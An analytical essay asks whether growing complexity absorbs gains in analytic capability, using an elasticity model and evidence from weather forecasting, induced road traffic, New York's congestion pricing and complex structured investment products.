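# Does growing complexity use up the gains from more capable AI? Evidence from roads, finance, law, software and AI oversight

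## The question, and how to tell whether a gain was used up

Oversight means watching a system, checking it and being able to correct it on behalf of the people it affects. Supervisors oversee banks, auditors oversee company accounts, reviewers oversee computer code, and AI developers try to oversee the models they train. How well they do this depends on analytic capability, which is how much a person, institution or machine can read, calculate and check in a given time at a given cost. It depends just as much on complexity, which is how much work it takes to understand or check what they oversee.

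Artificial intelligence raises analytic capability. Suppose an AI model lets an overseer review a contract in a minute where a lawyer once needed an hour. The people who write contracts have the same models. If they respond by writing contracts that take sixty times as much work to follow, the overseer needs an hour again. Absorption occurs when a gain in analytic capability causes new complexity that uses up the gain. Whether this happens, and how much of the gain is used up, are empirical questions, and the answers may differ a good deal between systems.

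### Who holds the worry, and who doubts it

Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI, raises this worry in an essay on AI and "epistemics", meaning how people make sense of the world and work out what is true. Forethought expects AI to improve people's ability to process information, but also expects the world to become more complex. If AI makes technical progress much faster than it is today, the world becomes harder to follow, and beyond some speed even the best AI tools might not let people keep up. The essay also describes more direct ways AI can make the world harder to understand. AI can produce plausible but wrong text in fields where checking is hard, and people with something to hide can use it to obscure important facts with technicalities or bury them in large numbers of readable reports.

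Vivek Haldar reaches a similar view in *The Complexity Ratchet*, starting from the debate over whether AI will leave people without work. When spreadsheets appeared, many expected them to end the accounting profession. On Haldar's account, they instead made elaborate financial engineering easy, and firms then needed more accountants to manage it. Haldar suspects that word processors similarly made it easy to write bills in Congress that run to thousands of pages. The process is a ratchet because the structures stay in place, and people continue to need machines to run them after using machines to build them.

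The essay offers little evidence. Haldar guesses, without citing a source, that spreadsheets multiplied the number of accountants by ten or a hundred. Even a sound figure would not show whether company accounts have become more or less transparent, which is what investors and tax authorities want to know. Haldar also acknowledges that AI might manage the new complexity with little human help, much as farming now feeds the planet with far fewer farmers than it once had. The essay's reason for expecting otherwise is that people can only eat and store so much food, while financial and legal structures can keep growing as long as somebody finds them useful. This is probably the essay's most helpful point for oversight, because it suggests looking for absorption in things made of rules and text, which have no physical limit.

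The opposing view also appears in Forethought's essay. According to the essay, complexity and irreducible uncertainty limit how well people can understand the world, but there is "a lot of room for improvement" below that limit, partly because good AI tools help people to handle complexity. A footnote gives the example of people browsing with tools that trace where a claim came from and flag loaded rhetoric. Politicians adapt by using subtler language, but readers still end up well ahead, because provenance is hard to fake and the crudest rhetoric has gone. The added complexity in this example uses up only part of the gain. Overall, the essay concludes that things could go either way, because good tools help people to make better tools, while bad information makes it harder to notice that the information is bad.

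Neither side, then, denies that complexity responds to a gain. The disagreement is over how strongly, and neither essay offers a measurement.

### Older versions of the idea

Jevons (1865), in *The Coal Question*, argued that engines and furnaces that need less coal for the same work lead a country to burn more coal in total, because people find new uses for cheaper power. In one of his examples, Scottish ironmasters cut the coal they used per ton of iron to less than a third, and their total coal consumption rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold.

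*Parkinson's Law* (Parkinson, 1955) is a satirical essay that uses real figures to argue that officials make work for each other. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of British Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569, while the number of capital ships in commission fell from 62 to 20. The essay also describes an invented office where seven people are all kept busy handling a letter that one man used to handle, and they send the same reply he would have written alone.

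Tainter (1988), in *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, argued that societies add complexity to solve problems, and that beyond some point each further layer takes more resources and brings less benefit. Tainter finds this pattern in information processing, among other areas. In this account, societies add complexity in response to outside stress, such as failing harvests or enemies on the border, so the theory is more about diminishing returns than about gains being absorbed.

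The mathematics closest to the question is in Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which treats regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance picks a row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. If no column contains the same outcome twice, a regulator with three moves who faces nine possible disturbances cannot narrow the outcomes to fewer than three. In logarithms, the variety of outcomes cannot be less than V(D) − V(R), the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the regulator's responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes it one of four conditions for people to stay in control of what they care about in a world with AI; the others are the ability to set goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting,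 and sufficient agreement between the goals of a system's parts. Ashby's theorem takes V(D) as given, whereas the worry about AI is that an increase in V(R) will itself increase V(D).

### A way of keeping score

None of these writers offers a measure that would work for things as different as roads and tax codes, so the following model is a home-made one, put together for comparing cases. Write A for the overseer's analytic capability and C for the complexity of the system. Legibility, L, is how well the overseer can understand the system with the capability available:

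L = A / C

The absorption rate, e, is the percentage rise in C caused by a one per cent rise in A. Economists would call it an elasticity. If e is constant and nothing else changes, C grows in proportion to A^e and L in proportion to A^(1 − e). The results for a doubling and a tenfold rise in A are as follows.

| Absorption rate e | C when A doubles | L when A doubles | L when A rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
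| 0 | × 1 | × 2 | × 10 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 1.41 | × 3.16 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 1.2 | × 2.30 | × 0.87 | × 0.63 |

The overseer keeps the whole gain at e = 0 and none of it at e = 1. At e = 1.2, a doubling of capability leaves the overseer 13 per cent worse off than if nobody had got the new tools. Larger gains widen these differences. After a tenfold rise in capability, the overseer understands the system about three times as well as before if e = 0.5, but less than two-thirds as well if e = 1.2.

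Complexity also grows for reasons unrelated to A. A bank that expands into twenty countries becomes harder to supervise whether or not the supervisor has bought new software. If B stands for the effect of all such causes, then C = B × A^e. If A doubles, and C doubles only because B did, then e is 0. Legibility is unchanged, just as it would be if e were 1 and B had stayed constant. But without the better tools, legibility would have halved, so the tools made it twice what it would otherwise have been.

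The model is crude in several ways, the worst being that complexity has no single unit. It has three sources, which can change independently. Volume is the quantity of material, such as pages, transactions or lines of code. Intricacy is how much the parts depend on one another, as when a reader has to read six other clauses to understand one. Deliberate obscurity is complexity added to keep other people from understanding. Faster reading helps fairly directly with volume and less directly with intricacy. People who obscure things deliberately can be expected to add more complexity when readers improve.

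Length is the measure researchers most often have available, but it captures little besides volume. A telephone directory is long but requires no understanding, and a specialist can spend a day on a one-line formula for the payout on a bond. Length can even fall as a text becomes harder to follow, as when a drafter replaces ten pages of worked examples with a cross-reference.

A is also not a single number, because a bank's analysts, its regulator and its customers have different capabilities. A product may become easier for one of them to understand and harder for another. If only the builders get better tools, overseers fall behind, but not because complexity absorbed their gain, since they never had one. The value of e may well change over time too, as people learn what the new tools allow. For these reasons, it seems wiser to place cases in rough bands (near 0, clearly between 0 and 1,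 about 1, above 1) than to quote an absorption rate to one decimal place.

### Three tests

To show that complexity used up a gain, a case has to pass three tests:

1. The overseers' analytic capability rose.
2. That rise caused the added complexity.
3. An outcome of oversight, as opposed to an input, failed to improve.

Capability is usually the easiest to establish, though it is worth asking whose capability rose, and whether the overseers used the tools they had.

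Causation is much harder to establish. Computing power and the length of the tax code have both increased, but so does nearly everything in a growing economy. Two rising curves are consistent with complexity absorbing the gains. They are equally consistent with complexity coming first and overseers buying tools to cope with it, which is roughly Tainter's view of how societies grow, or with wealth and trade driving both. The match could also be a coincidence. Wirth's law, the programmers' saying that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up, appears at first sight to describe the same kind of correlation.

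There would be better evidence that a new tool caused complexity to rise if the rise came soon after the tool arrived, mainly in the places where it arrived, and not in a comparison group without it. It would also help to have records in which designers said they built something elaborate because the tools now allowed it, or because they knew who would be reading. Transport researchers face the same difficulty when they try to separate induced traffic, the driving that a new road itself causes, from traffic that would have come anyway.

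Popular versions of the argument most often leave out the test of outcomes. Staff numbers, budgets, hours worked and pages read are inputs. Outcomes include frauds caught, faults found before they do harm, losses avoided, and the time it takes someone to correct a mistake. Haldar's accountants and Parkinson's officials are inputs, although Parkinson's story of the seven-man letter does include an outcome, the unchanged reply. Inputs alone can mislead, as in the Scottish iron trade, where someone who looked only at coal use would conclude that the saving had been used up several times over and would miss the thirtyfold increase in iron production. Similarly, an audit firm that does ten times the work it did a generation ago may be providing much more oversight.

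A small improvement in an outcome is harder to interpret than no improvement. Complexity may have used up part of the gain, or it may have used up none of it and further improvements were harder because the easy ones came first. Telling these apart requires some idea of how much the outcome would have improved if nothing had changed in response to the gain.

### Weather forecasting as the zero case

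Learning to predict the weather does not make the atmosphere more complicated. Its complexity comes from physics and nobody designs it to confuse forecasters, so e is 0 more or less by construction. Forecasting also has unusually good outcome records, because forecasters compare each day's forecast with the weather that followed.

Weather forecasts have improved greatly over the long run. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) estimates that forecasts three to ten days ahead have gained about one day per decade, so the six-day forecast of 2015 was as accurate as the five-day forecast of 2005. According to WMO's *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, a skilful forecast ten days ahead was "little more than a dream" in 1976. Forecasters reached ten days in February 2010.

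AI has added to the gain. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a machine-learning model, AIFS, into daily service on 25 February 2025. On 1 July it added an ensemble version, which runs many forecasts from slightly different starting points to show the range of likely weather. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that errors in the medium range (out to about two weeks) are typically 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of the centre's physics-based model. For rain and snow, the AI forecasts are as accurate as physics-based forecasts made half a day to a day later. Slides by Haiden (2026) show that the AI ensemble makes 10 to 20 per cent fewer large errors in winter temperature outside the tropics, though it is not always better over Europe. ECMWF says the 2026 upgrade makes the AI model better than the physics-based one on waves and snow cover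 too.

Hurricane track forecasts have also improved. In September, Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's model was leading for a second season. Its track forecasts were more accurate than all other publicly available guidance and the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model gives up to an extra day of warning. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, conventional models first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while the AI model forecast from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm is weak evidence, but this result is consistent with the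 season's averages.

AIFS predicts the position of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based model but tends to underestimate their strength. It also uses a coarser grid, 31 kilometres compared with the physics-based model's 9, which is one reason why ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based model indispensable. The centre's advisory committee noted a small drop in AIFS's skill over the preceding twelve months, which several other machine-learning models shared. In finance or law, people would suspect that someone had adapted to the models, but storms don't adapt, so meteorologists can look for the cause in the models or in the year's weather.

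Weather forecasting also shows that a gain can shrink without absorption. Small errors in the starting conditions grow as a forecast runs forward, and they set limits that computing power cannot remove. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for high-impact weather and about a month for large-scale patterns. By 2015 forecasting centres were solving their equations at about half a billion points for every time step, yet after decades of such growth forecasts were still gaining only about a day of range per decade. The ratio of forecast skill to computing power fell steeply because each further day was harder to predict than the last, even though the atmosphere had not become more complicated. A disappointing return on analytic capability is therefore weak evidence of absorption by itself, in any field.

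### Checking and understanding

Checking a result establishes that it is correct. Understanding it means being able to say why it is correct and predict what follows. The two often go together, but people have begun to check AI forecasts without understanding them.

A physics-based model solves equations for wind, pressure, density and temperature, so when a forecast fails, meteorologists can often work back to the reason. Bauer and colleagues describe a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014. They traced the error back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations were scarce. When they reran the forecast with that region held close to the observed state, about half of the error over Europe disappeared. Meteorologists have less to reason with when a model has learned its rules from past weather. Anyone can still check its forecasts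 against what happened, and a mayor deciding whether to evacuate a coast needs a well-checked track record more than an explanation.

AI may help more with checking than with understanding. A reader commenting on Forethought's essay argues that most of the work of finding out what is true is checking: tracing claims to their sources, following the evidence behind them, and collecting the best arguments for and against. On this view, AI helps mainly by making such clerical work abundant. The essay raises a related worry, that people who hand their thinking to AI may lose the ability to think critically.

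A single system could therefore have an absorption rate near 0 for checking and near 1 for understanding. Its overseer could reject results that fail a check, but would struggle to foresee a failure that nobody thought to check for. Weather forecasters can tolerate this limitation because they find out within days whether they were right and can try again. A bank supervisor may wait ten years to find out, and by then the losses have already happened.

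## Road building and traffic

When a highway agency widens a crowded road, trips become quicker, and some people start driving on it who used to take the train, travel at another hour or stay at home. Transport researchers call the extra traffic induced demand, or induced travel. The economist Anthony Downs suggested in 1962 that traffic on city highways rises in proportion to the amount of highway, so building more does not relieve congestion. Economists have since tested the idea on more than two hundred American metropolitan areas, making it the best-measured case of absorption.

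### How new lanes fill up

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, explain the mechanism with a model of supply and demand. Let R be the lane-kilometres of road in a city and Q the vehicle-kilometres that people drive on them. For a given R, the average cost of driving a kilometre, AC, rises with Q, because each extra car slows the others down. P(Q) is the most that anyone would pay to drive one more kilometre, and it falls as Q rises, because people make their most valuable trips first. Traffic settles where the two are equal:

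P(Q) = AC(R, Q)

New lanes lower the average cost of a trip at every level of traffic. At the old traffic level, a trip now costs less than the next driver is willing to pay, so driving increases until willingness to pay again equals average cost. The demand curve determines how much of the time saving remains. The road stays faster if few people want to drive more, but if many would do so for a slightly lower cost, traffic grows until the trip is almost as slow as before.

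The road elasticity of traffic is the percentage rise in Q caused by a one per cent rise in R. It has the same form as the absorption rate, with lanes corresponding to capability, traffic to load and speed to the outcome.

A hypothetical city has 1,000 lane-kilometres of highway and 10 million vehicle-kilometres of driving a day, so its average lane carries 10,000 vehicles a day. If the state added 100 lane-kilometres and driving did not increase, the average lane would carry 9,091 vehicles. At an elasticity of 0.75, traffic would grow to 10.74 million vehicle-kilometres and the average lane would carry 9,765 vehicles, so about a quarter of the reduction would remain. At 1.03, Duranton and Turner's preferred estimate for interstate highways, traffic would grow to 11.03 million vehicle-kilometres and the average lane would carry 10,029 vehicles, slightly more than before the expansion.

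### Separating cause from effect

Duranton and Turner used federal highway records for 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Over those twenty years, the average area's interstate lanes grew by 12 per cent, while the traffic on them slightly more than doubled. Most of the traffic growth had other causes, such as rising population, so comparing the two growth rates directly would overstate the elasticity, putting it at about 6. With an elasticity of 1.03, the new lanes account for a rise of about 13 per cent, and traffic would have grown by roughly 80 per cent without them.

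Comparing cities with many roads to cities with few is better but still flawed, because traffic also affects how many roads are built. Governments may build where they expect driving to grow, which makes the elasticity look too large. They may also build in declining cities to prop them up, which makes it look too small. Duranton and Turner therefore estimated the elasticity in three ways.

The first estimate, 0.86, came from comparing cities after adjusting for population, climate and terrain. The second, 1.00, came from changes within each city from one decade to the next, which removes the effect of the city's permanent features. Neither method rules out that a city got new roads because of something else that was affecting its traffic at the time.

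The third method uses instruments, which in statistics are things that predict how many roads a city has but have no other connection with how much people drive there today. Duranton and Turner found three on old maps:

- the routes of major exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, since explorers looked for easy ways across the country and many interstates follow the same ground
- the main railway lines of 1898, many of which later became roads
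- a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, which was meant to link the big cities of the time by direct routes and serve national defence.

An officer looking for a route from Sacramento to the Great Basin in 1849 was not planning for the traffic of 1993. The 1947 highway plan is a little less removed from modern traffic, but the kilometres planned for each city closely follow its size around 1950 and are unrelated to how fast it was growing. The method still needs to correct for population, because big cities were assigned more highway and also have more driving for other reasons.

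With all three instruments together, the elasticity is 1.03, with a standard error of 0.11, so values from about 0.8 to 1.25 fit the data. Used separately, the 1947 plan gives 1.10, the railways 1.03 and the explorers 0.75 (standard error 0.18). These estimates are too imprecise to treat the elasticity as a constant. The stronger argument for a figure near 1 is that three methods with different weaknesses give similar estimates. The estimates from instruments are also slightly higher than those from simple comparison, which suggests that governments tended to build where people had less demand for driving. If so, the simple comparison understates absorption.

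Three other results are consistent with this. Lanes added between 1983 and 1993 do not help predict traffic growth between 1993 and 2003, so traffic seems to mostly finish responding to new lanes within a decade. Traffic per lane grew fastest where it had been lightest. Cities with more buses had no less driving on their interstates, which is what one would expect if other drivers take the road space that bus passengers free up.

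For major urban roads other than interstates, the estimates run from 0.67 to 0.89. The old maps do not predict these roads well, so Duranton and Turner could only use the simple comparison, and it is safer to describe the value as "clearly between 0 and 1" than as "about 1". The highway records also include traffic but not speeds, so the conclusion that congestion did not improve rests on the reasonable assumption that a lane with as many vehicles on it moves no faster.

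### Where the extra driving comes from

Duranton and Turner also asked who does the additional driving when an average metropolitan area expands its interstates by 10 per cent.

| Source of the extra traffic | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Residents driving more | 9–39% |
| Trucks and other commercial traffic | 19–29% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Traffic diverted from other major roads | 0–10% |

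The upper ends of these ranges add up to 99 per cent and the lower ends to 33 per cent, so the four sources explain the whole increase only if each is near the top of its range, and the list may be incomplete. The small share for diversion is the most informative figure, because if most of the new traffic had come from parallel streets, those streets would have become quieter and the city would have kept the gain there instead of on the highway.

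The list also shows why a forecast made before the road opens is likely to understate the response. A planner can ask today's commuters whether they would switch to a faster route, but cannot ask a haulage company that hasn't built its warehouse or a family that will move to the area in eight years.

### Lower estimates and the Californian dispute

Earlier studies of whole regions generally found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Manville (2024), in *Induced Travel Demand Estimation Revisited*, gives two reasons for the lower figures in the older literature. Many of the studies did not adequately account for the fact that traffic also leads to road building, and some counted new traffic only along the widened road instead of across the region. Manville concludes that an elasticity of 1 is appropriate for ordinary free lanes, but allows that widening an existing route may have a different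 effect from building a new one.

The elasticity matters a great deal in California, where the state treats additional driving as environmental damage that a road project has to offset. Caltrans' *Updated Estimates of Induced Travel Demand from Roadway Expansions* (2026) explains that the state transportation department's assessments rely on a calculator with an elasticity of 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways. In Manville's example, the calculator predicts that 20 new lane-miles in the Riverside–San Bernardino area will produce 100.9 million extra vehicle-miles a year, or about 13,800 vehicles a day on each new lane. Using an elasticity of 1 means assuming that a new lane will carry as much traffic as the average existing lane.

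Manville chaired a panel of academics and transport practitioners on the question in 2023. The academics were more willing to accept the calculator's figure. Many of the practitioners thought it didn't account for local conditions and preferred travel demand models, which simulate trips through a particular network. Manville replies that even people who work with these models acknowledge that the models tend to underestimate induced travel, because they handle feedback poorly.

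The rural objection seems stronger. Widening an empty road hardly changes travel time, so the supply-and-demand model itself predicts little extra driving. According to CARB's *Assessing Induced Travel Methodology Trends and Value of Further State Technical Guidance*, a project description from the state's air quality regulator, both the Los Angeles transport authority and a task force for 26 rural counties have published critiques of the state's approach. The task force's slides, RCTF's *Rural Induced Demand Study* (2025), quote a state plan to improve guidance on "the low VMT impact of many rural projects", where VMT means vehicle miles travelled. Duranton and Turner's data are inconclusive. The rural argument predicts that elasticity rises as roads become busier. Their estimate instead falls slightly between 1983 and 2003, but the decline is not statistically significant once they allow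 for geography. Caltrans has commissioned new estimates for bridges and tunnels, for traffic without trucks, and for highways other than interstates.

Adding capacity to an empty road brings little benefit even if the elasticity is low, because drivers there were not losing time to congestion.

### What the extra trips are worth

Some members of Manville's panel, including academics who accepted the elasticity of 1, made a different objection, that driving has benefits. A city with 10 per cent more lanes, 10 per cent more traffic and the same speeds has 10 per cent more travel, much as Jevons's ironmasters used more coal but made far more iron. The new lanes succeeded if their purpose was to let more people and goods move.

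The gain to drivers is less clear. Duranton and Turner show that if the cost of driving depends only on how crowded each lane is, an elasticity of 1 implies a flat demand curve. The additional trips are then worth roughly the time and fuel they take, so the people who make them gain little. Other people may gain more. Duranton and Turner cite research in which shops and firms in rural counties earned more after an interstate opened there.

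The same question applies to oversight. If a regulator can review twice as many products and firms respond by offering twice as many, each product gets as much scrutiny as before and customers have more choice. Whether the gain was wasted depends on how useful the extra products are.

### New York's congestion charge

Duranton and Turner conclude that neither new roads nor more public transport will cure congestion, which leaves charging for road use as the main candidate. In terms of their model, a toll changes the point where traffic settles:

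P(Q) = AC(R, Q) + toll

On a free road, time lost in traffic eventually discourages additional drivers. A toll deters some drivers by charging them instead, so the road can stay faster even though many people would still like to use it.

On 5 January 2025, New York City began charging most car drivers $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak times, and 75 per cent less off-peak. The city added no lanes, so this is a test of whether a price can preserve a gain in speed, not of induced demand as such. But faster streets still give drivers a reason to come back, as new lanes would.

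In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) measured speeds with Google Maps data. To estimate what would have happened without the toll, they constructed a synthetic control, a combination of other large US cities that followed New York's pattern before the toll. In the 2025 versions, the control cities were Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore.

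The first version, which covered only the first two months of the toll, found that speeds in the zone rose by 15 per cent. The latest revision, from August 2026, puts the rise at 11 per cent overall, with 15 per cent in the first four months and 10 per cent after that. Cook and colleagues think some drivers returned when they learned that the streets were faster. On that reading, induced demand cancelled about a third of the early gain and the toll preserved the rest. Average speeds before the toll were 8.2 miles an hour, according to NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program* (2025), a summary of the first version, so an 11 per cent gain is a little under one mile an hour.

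Cook and colleagues found little sign that the toll had pushed traffic into other neighbourhoods, although many people had expected this before the launch. On roads where at least 80 per cent of drivers were on trips through the zone, such as the Lincoln and Holland tunnels, speeds rose by 6.4 per cent. Even where fewer than 20 per cent were, speeds on highways and main roads rose by 1 to 1.5 per cent. These small gains add up over many trips. The group's 2025 slides, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, estimate that 274,000 priced car trips a day saved a total of 12,780 hours, while 27.3 million unpriced trips saved 89,930 hours. An average priced trip therefore saved less than three minutes, for a toll of about $7.90. With time valued at $40 an hour, drivers as a whole were better off, but those who paid were worse off before counting anything the city did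 with the money.

Other measurements are mixed. *Twenty months of the toll* (SparkyData, 2026) reports that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4 per cent lower than a year earlier, so the number of vehicles entering the zone is not climbing back. But the city's indicator of yellow taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records, while state figures show speeds in the zone up by 4 per cent in 2025. These figures can all be right, because a before-and-after comparison includes the effects of everything else that changed on the streets, whereas Cook and colleagues try to estimate how slow the streets would have been without the toll. A fixed toll does not prevent traffic from growing for other reasons, and New York's is due to rise to $12 in 2028.

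Choosing a comparison is difficult. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) points out that a city with a different daily rhythm may not follow Manhattan hour by hour, while a comparison within New York is biased if the toll also affects the comparison streets. The paper studies the local economy, but the same problem applies to traffic. In *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, Prajapati (2026) compared streets in the zone with Manhattan streets just to the north and found a 42 per cent fall in traffic, which is hard to reconcile with the official estimate of 11 per cent fewer vehicles entering. Prajapati also found 25 per cent more traffic on East River bridges. That would suggest displacement, but it is a before-and-after figure with no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the speed estimates.

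### How far the comparison with oversight goes

Drivers slow each other down as a side effect of going somewhere, and each would prefer an empty road. This limits how much new capacity traffic absorbs. Once a trip takes as long as it did before the new lanes, additional drivers have no reason to join, so the elasticity should stop at about 1, which is roughly what Duranton and Turner find. People who complicate their accounts to keep an auditor from understanding them have no such reason to stop. Induced demand can explain why a gain disappears, but it gives no reason to expect oversight to end up worse than it started.

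Traffic is also a problem of load, with little intricacy. Each car takes up about the same amount of road, and an engineer can count cars without knowing where they are going. The closest equivalent in oversight is a pile of similar forms waiting for an inspector. An intricate contract is different, because doubling the number of readers may not halve the time it takes to review.

This difference also limits how much a price could help. New York can charge for congestion because cameras can count vehicles at 60th Street. A regulator has no comparable way to measure how hard a document is to understand. It could charge by the page, but firms could then save money by writing shorter, denser documents.

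## Structured investment products sold to households

A bank that designs an investment for the public decides how hard it will be to understand, and may earn more if customers understand less. Retail finance is therefore a good place to look for deliberate obscurity, unlike road traffic, where drivers slow each other down by accident.

A structured product is an investment whose payout follows a formula that the bank fixes in advance, usually linked to a share price or a stock index. Buyers invest their money, often for several years, and have no further decisions to make. Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, put the European market at 770 billion euros in 2012, about 3 per cent of all financial savings. The overseers here are the buyers, their advisers and the regulators, and they have to understand the formula.

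### One investment in two versions

*Salient Attributes and Household Demand for Security Designs* (Vokata, 2024) describes two products that the same bank issued on the same day, both linked to the same share. They ran for six months, but a one-year version makes the arithmetic easier.

The first product pays 9.5 per cent interest, called the headline rate, and protects the buyer against the first 20 per cent of any fall in the share. Let S be the share's final price divided by its starting price. For each dollar invested, the buyer gets back

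1 + 0.095 − max(0, 0.80 − S)

The last term is zero unless the share ends more than 20 per cent down.

The second product has a headline rate of 18 per cent and protects against a fall of 35 per cent, so it looks better on both of the advertised figures. It also has a knock-in barrier. If the share drops below 65 per cent of its starting price on any day of the year, the protection disappears and the buyer bears the whole fall from the starting price. With M for the lowest price of the year as a fraction of the starting price, each dollar returns

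1 + 0.18 − max(0, 1 − S) if M is below 0.65, and 1 + 0.18 otherwise

For an investment of $1,000 in each, with the share starting at 100, the payouts are as follows.

| What the share does | Simple version | Barrier version |
|---|---|---|
| Ends at 105 without a large fall | $1,095 | $1,180 |
| Falls to 70 and stays there | $995 | $1,180 |
| Falls to 60, then recovers to 85 | $1,095 | $1,030 |
| Falls to 60 and stays there | $895 | $780 |

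Losses on the simple version start gradually. The barrier version pays $1,180 if the share finishes at 65 without ever going lower, but about $830 if it finishes a cent lower. To choose sensibly between them, a buyer needs to know how likely the share is to fall below 65 at any time in the year, and estimating that takes an option-pricing model.

### Fifty thousand payoff formulas

Célérier and Vallée studied 53,541 products that banks in 16 European countries issued between 2002 and 2010. A data company had rewritten each prospectus as a short English description in a consistent format, so differences in the banks' writing styles matter little. A program measured each product's complexity by the number of features in its payoff formula, such as a barrier, the number of scenarios, counted from words such as "if" and "otherwise", and the length of the description in characters.

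The average product had 2.5 features, but some were much harder to follow. Crédit Agricole's Jayanne 4, which took in more than 2 billion euros in 2007, tracked four stock indices for eight years. It credited 5 per cent a year for the first three years, then 5 per cent in any year when all four indices were at or above their starting levels. At the end it paid the greater of the total credits and the average of the basket's six-monthly readings. Buyers earned 1.8 per cent a year.

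Complexity rose by more than 15 per cent over the period, after adjustment for country, distributor, maturity and type of underlying asset. More complex products had higher yearly headline rates, by 0.29 percentage points for each extra feature, and more often exposed the buyer to a total loss on the investment.

Célérier and Vallée estimated what the banks earned by calculating the fair value of 141 products linked to the same index. The hidden markup, the gap between price and fair value, averaged 0.76 points, and each extra feature added about 0.34 points a year. Disclosed fees did not rise with complexity, so the additional profit came from the part of the price that customers couldn't see. Among products that had matured, each extra feature was associated with a yearly return 0.4 to 0.6 points lower (the paper's table and text differ). The markup sample is small, but both calculations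 suggest that customers did worse with more complex products.

This evidence does not show absorption. The first test fails for lack of evidence, because Célérier and Vallée did not measure whether buyers or regulators had become better at analysing products. Their data suggest that low interest rates were the cause instead. When the benchmark rate fell by one point, the gap between headline rates and the benchmark widened by 0.64 points, and formulas became more complex. In the notation C = B × A^e, that is a change in B.

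The motive is harder to establish. Economists have long argued that complex securities help people share risk by giving each investor a payout that suits them. Another theory is that banks cater to savers who want a high yield, and use complexity to advertise one that they are unlikely to have to pay. Higher risk in complex products fits both theories. Célérier and Vallée favour the catering theory because savings banks, whose customers are mostly rural or on low to middle incomes, sold more complex products than commercial banks did. The risk-sharing theory would explain this only if those customers had the most intricate preferences about risk.

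That argument seems persuasive, but the study has data only on formulas, prices and returns, not on what designers intended or customers understood. A bank that sincerely wanted to give savers more income when rates were low might have produced a similar pattern. Internal design documents would be better evidence of motive.

### What buyers pay for a better headline

Vokata's study of 28,000 products sold in the United States between 2006 and 2015 comes closer to isolating the effect of design. For each product, Vokata used the market prices of options to work out what headline rate the bank could have offered without the extra conditions. On average, the conditions added 11 percentage points to the headline rate, more than 85 per cent of the total, but they did not raise the returns investors received.

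Buyers nevertheless paid 0.35 to 0.60 points in extra fees for each point of added headline rate. The timing of sales helps show that the headline rate itself attracted them. Banks fix the rates and then take orders for a period. Option price moves before the rates were fixed changed both the headline rate and demand, while later moves, which could not affect the headline rate, left demand unchanged. Vokata estimates that buyers overpaid by $1.6 billion over ten years.

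Experience seems to help investors choose complex products. *Product Complexity, Investor Experience, and Returns* (De Genaro, Liberti and colleagues, 2024) covers 43,223 Brazilian products that banks issued and paid out between 2016 and 2019. Complex products returned 3.5 per cent less than simple ones on average, but the shortfall fell mainly on people who had never traded shares or derivatives. Investors with that experience did better on complex products than on simple ones. The experienced investors were younger, less wealthy and less likely to have a degree, so wealth and education do not explain the difference.

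Where they bought the products is part of the explanation. The poor returns on complex products were concentrated in those that banks sold directly to their own customers, especially banks with low capital or many complaints. Independent brokers appear to have screened out the worst products, and experienced investors were more likely to use these brokers. Because investors chose their own brokers, the study cannot fully separate the broker's skill from the customer's. But it suggests that buyers can get much of the benefit of analytic capability by relying on someone else's.

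### Why sellers add complexity

*Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) models a market in which every firm sells the same product and chooses a price and how complicated to make that price. Informed buyers find the lowest price, while the rest buy from whichever firm they come across. More complicated prices leave fewer buyers informed, which helps firms with high prices but hurts those with low prices. When another competitor enters, each firm is less likely to be the cheapest, so uninformed buyers become more valuable to it and it makes its price more complicated.

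The result assumes that complexity confuses buyers and that they don't treat it as a warning. If buyers assumed that a firm with complicated prices had something to hide, they would go elsewhere and the strategy would fail. Gaudeul and Sugden (2009), in *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods*, model a milder reaction, in which buyers favour offers that are easy to compare. This preference discourages needless complexity and gives firms a reason to adopt a common standard.

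The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tested the mechanism in a laboratory (Beckett 2024, *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets*). Two sellers competed for two buyers with identical imaginary objects, each worth 800 tokens to a buyer and costing 100 to make. In some markets sellers quoted a single price, and in others they could split it into as many as 16 parts, which buyers had to add up themselves. Splitting raised the average price paid by more than 70 per cent. The rate of buyers' mistakes, a little over 1 per cent with single prices, rose by more than 16 percentage points.

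In a follow-up experiment, complexity raised prices by 69 per cent with two sellers and by 38 per cent with four, so competition partly protected buyers' money. But buyers made mistakes 20.1 per cent of the time with four sellers, compared with 9.9 per cent with two. The only difficulty was adding up sixteen numbers, which any phone can do, so a small gain in capability would have removed the sellers' advantage in this experiment, although a real seller could respond by changing the offer.

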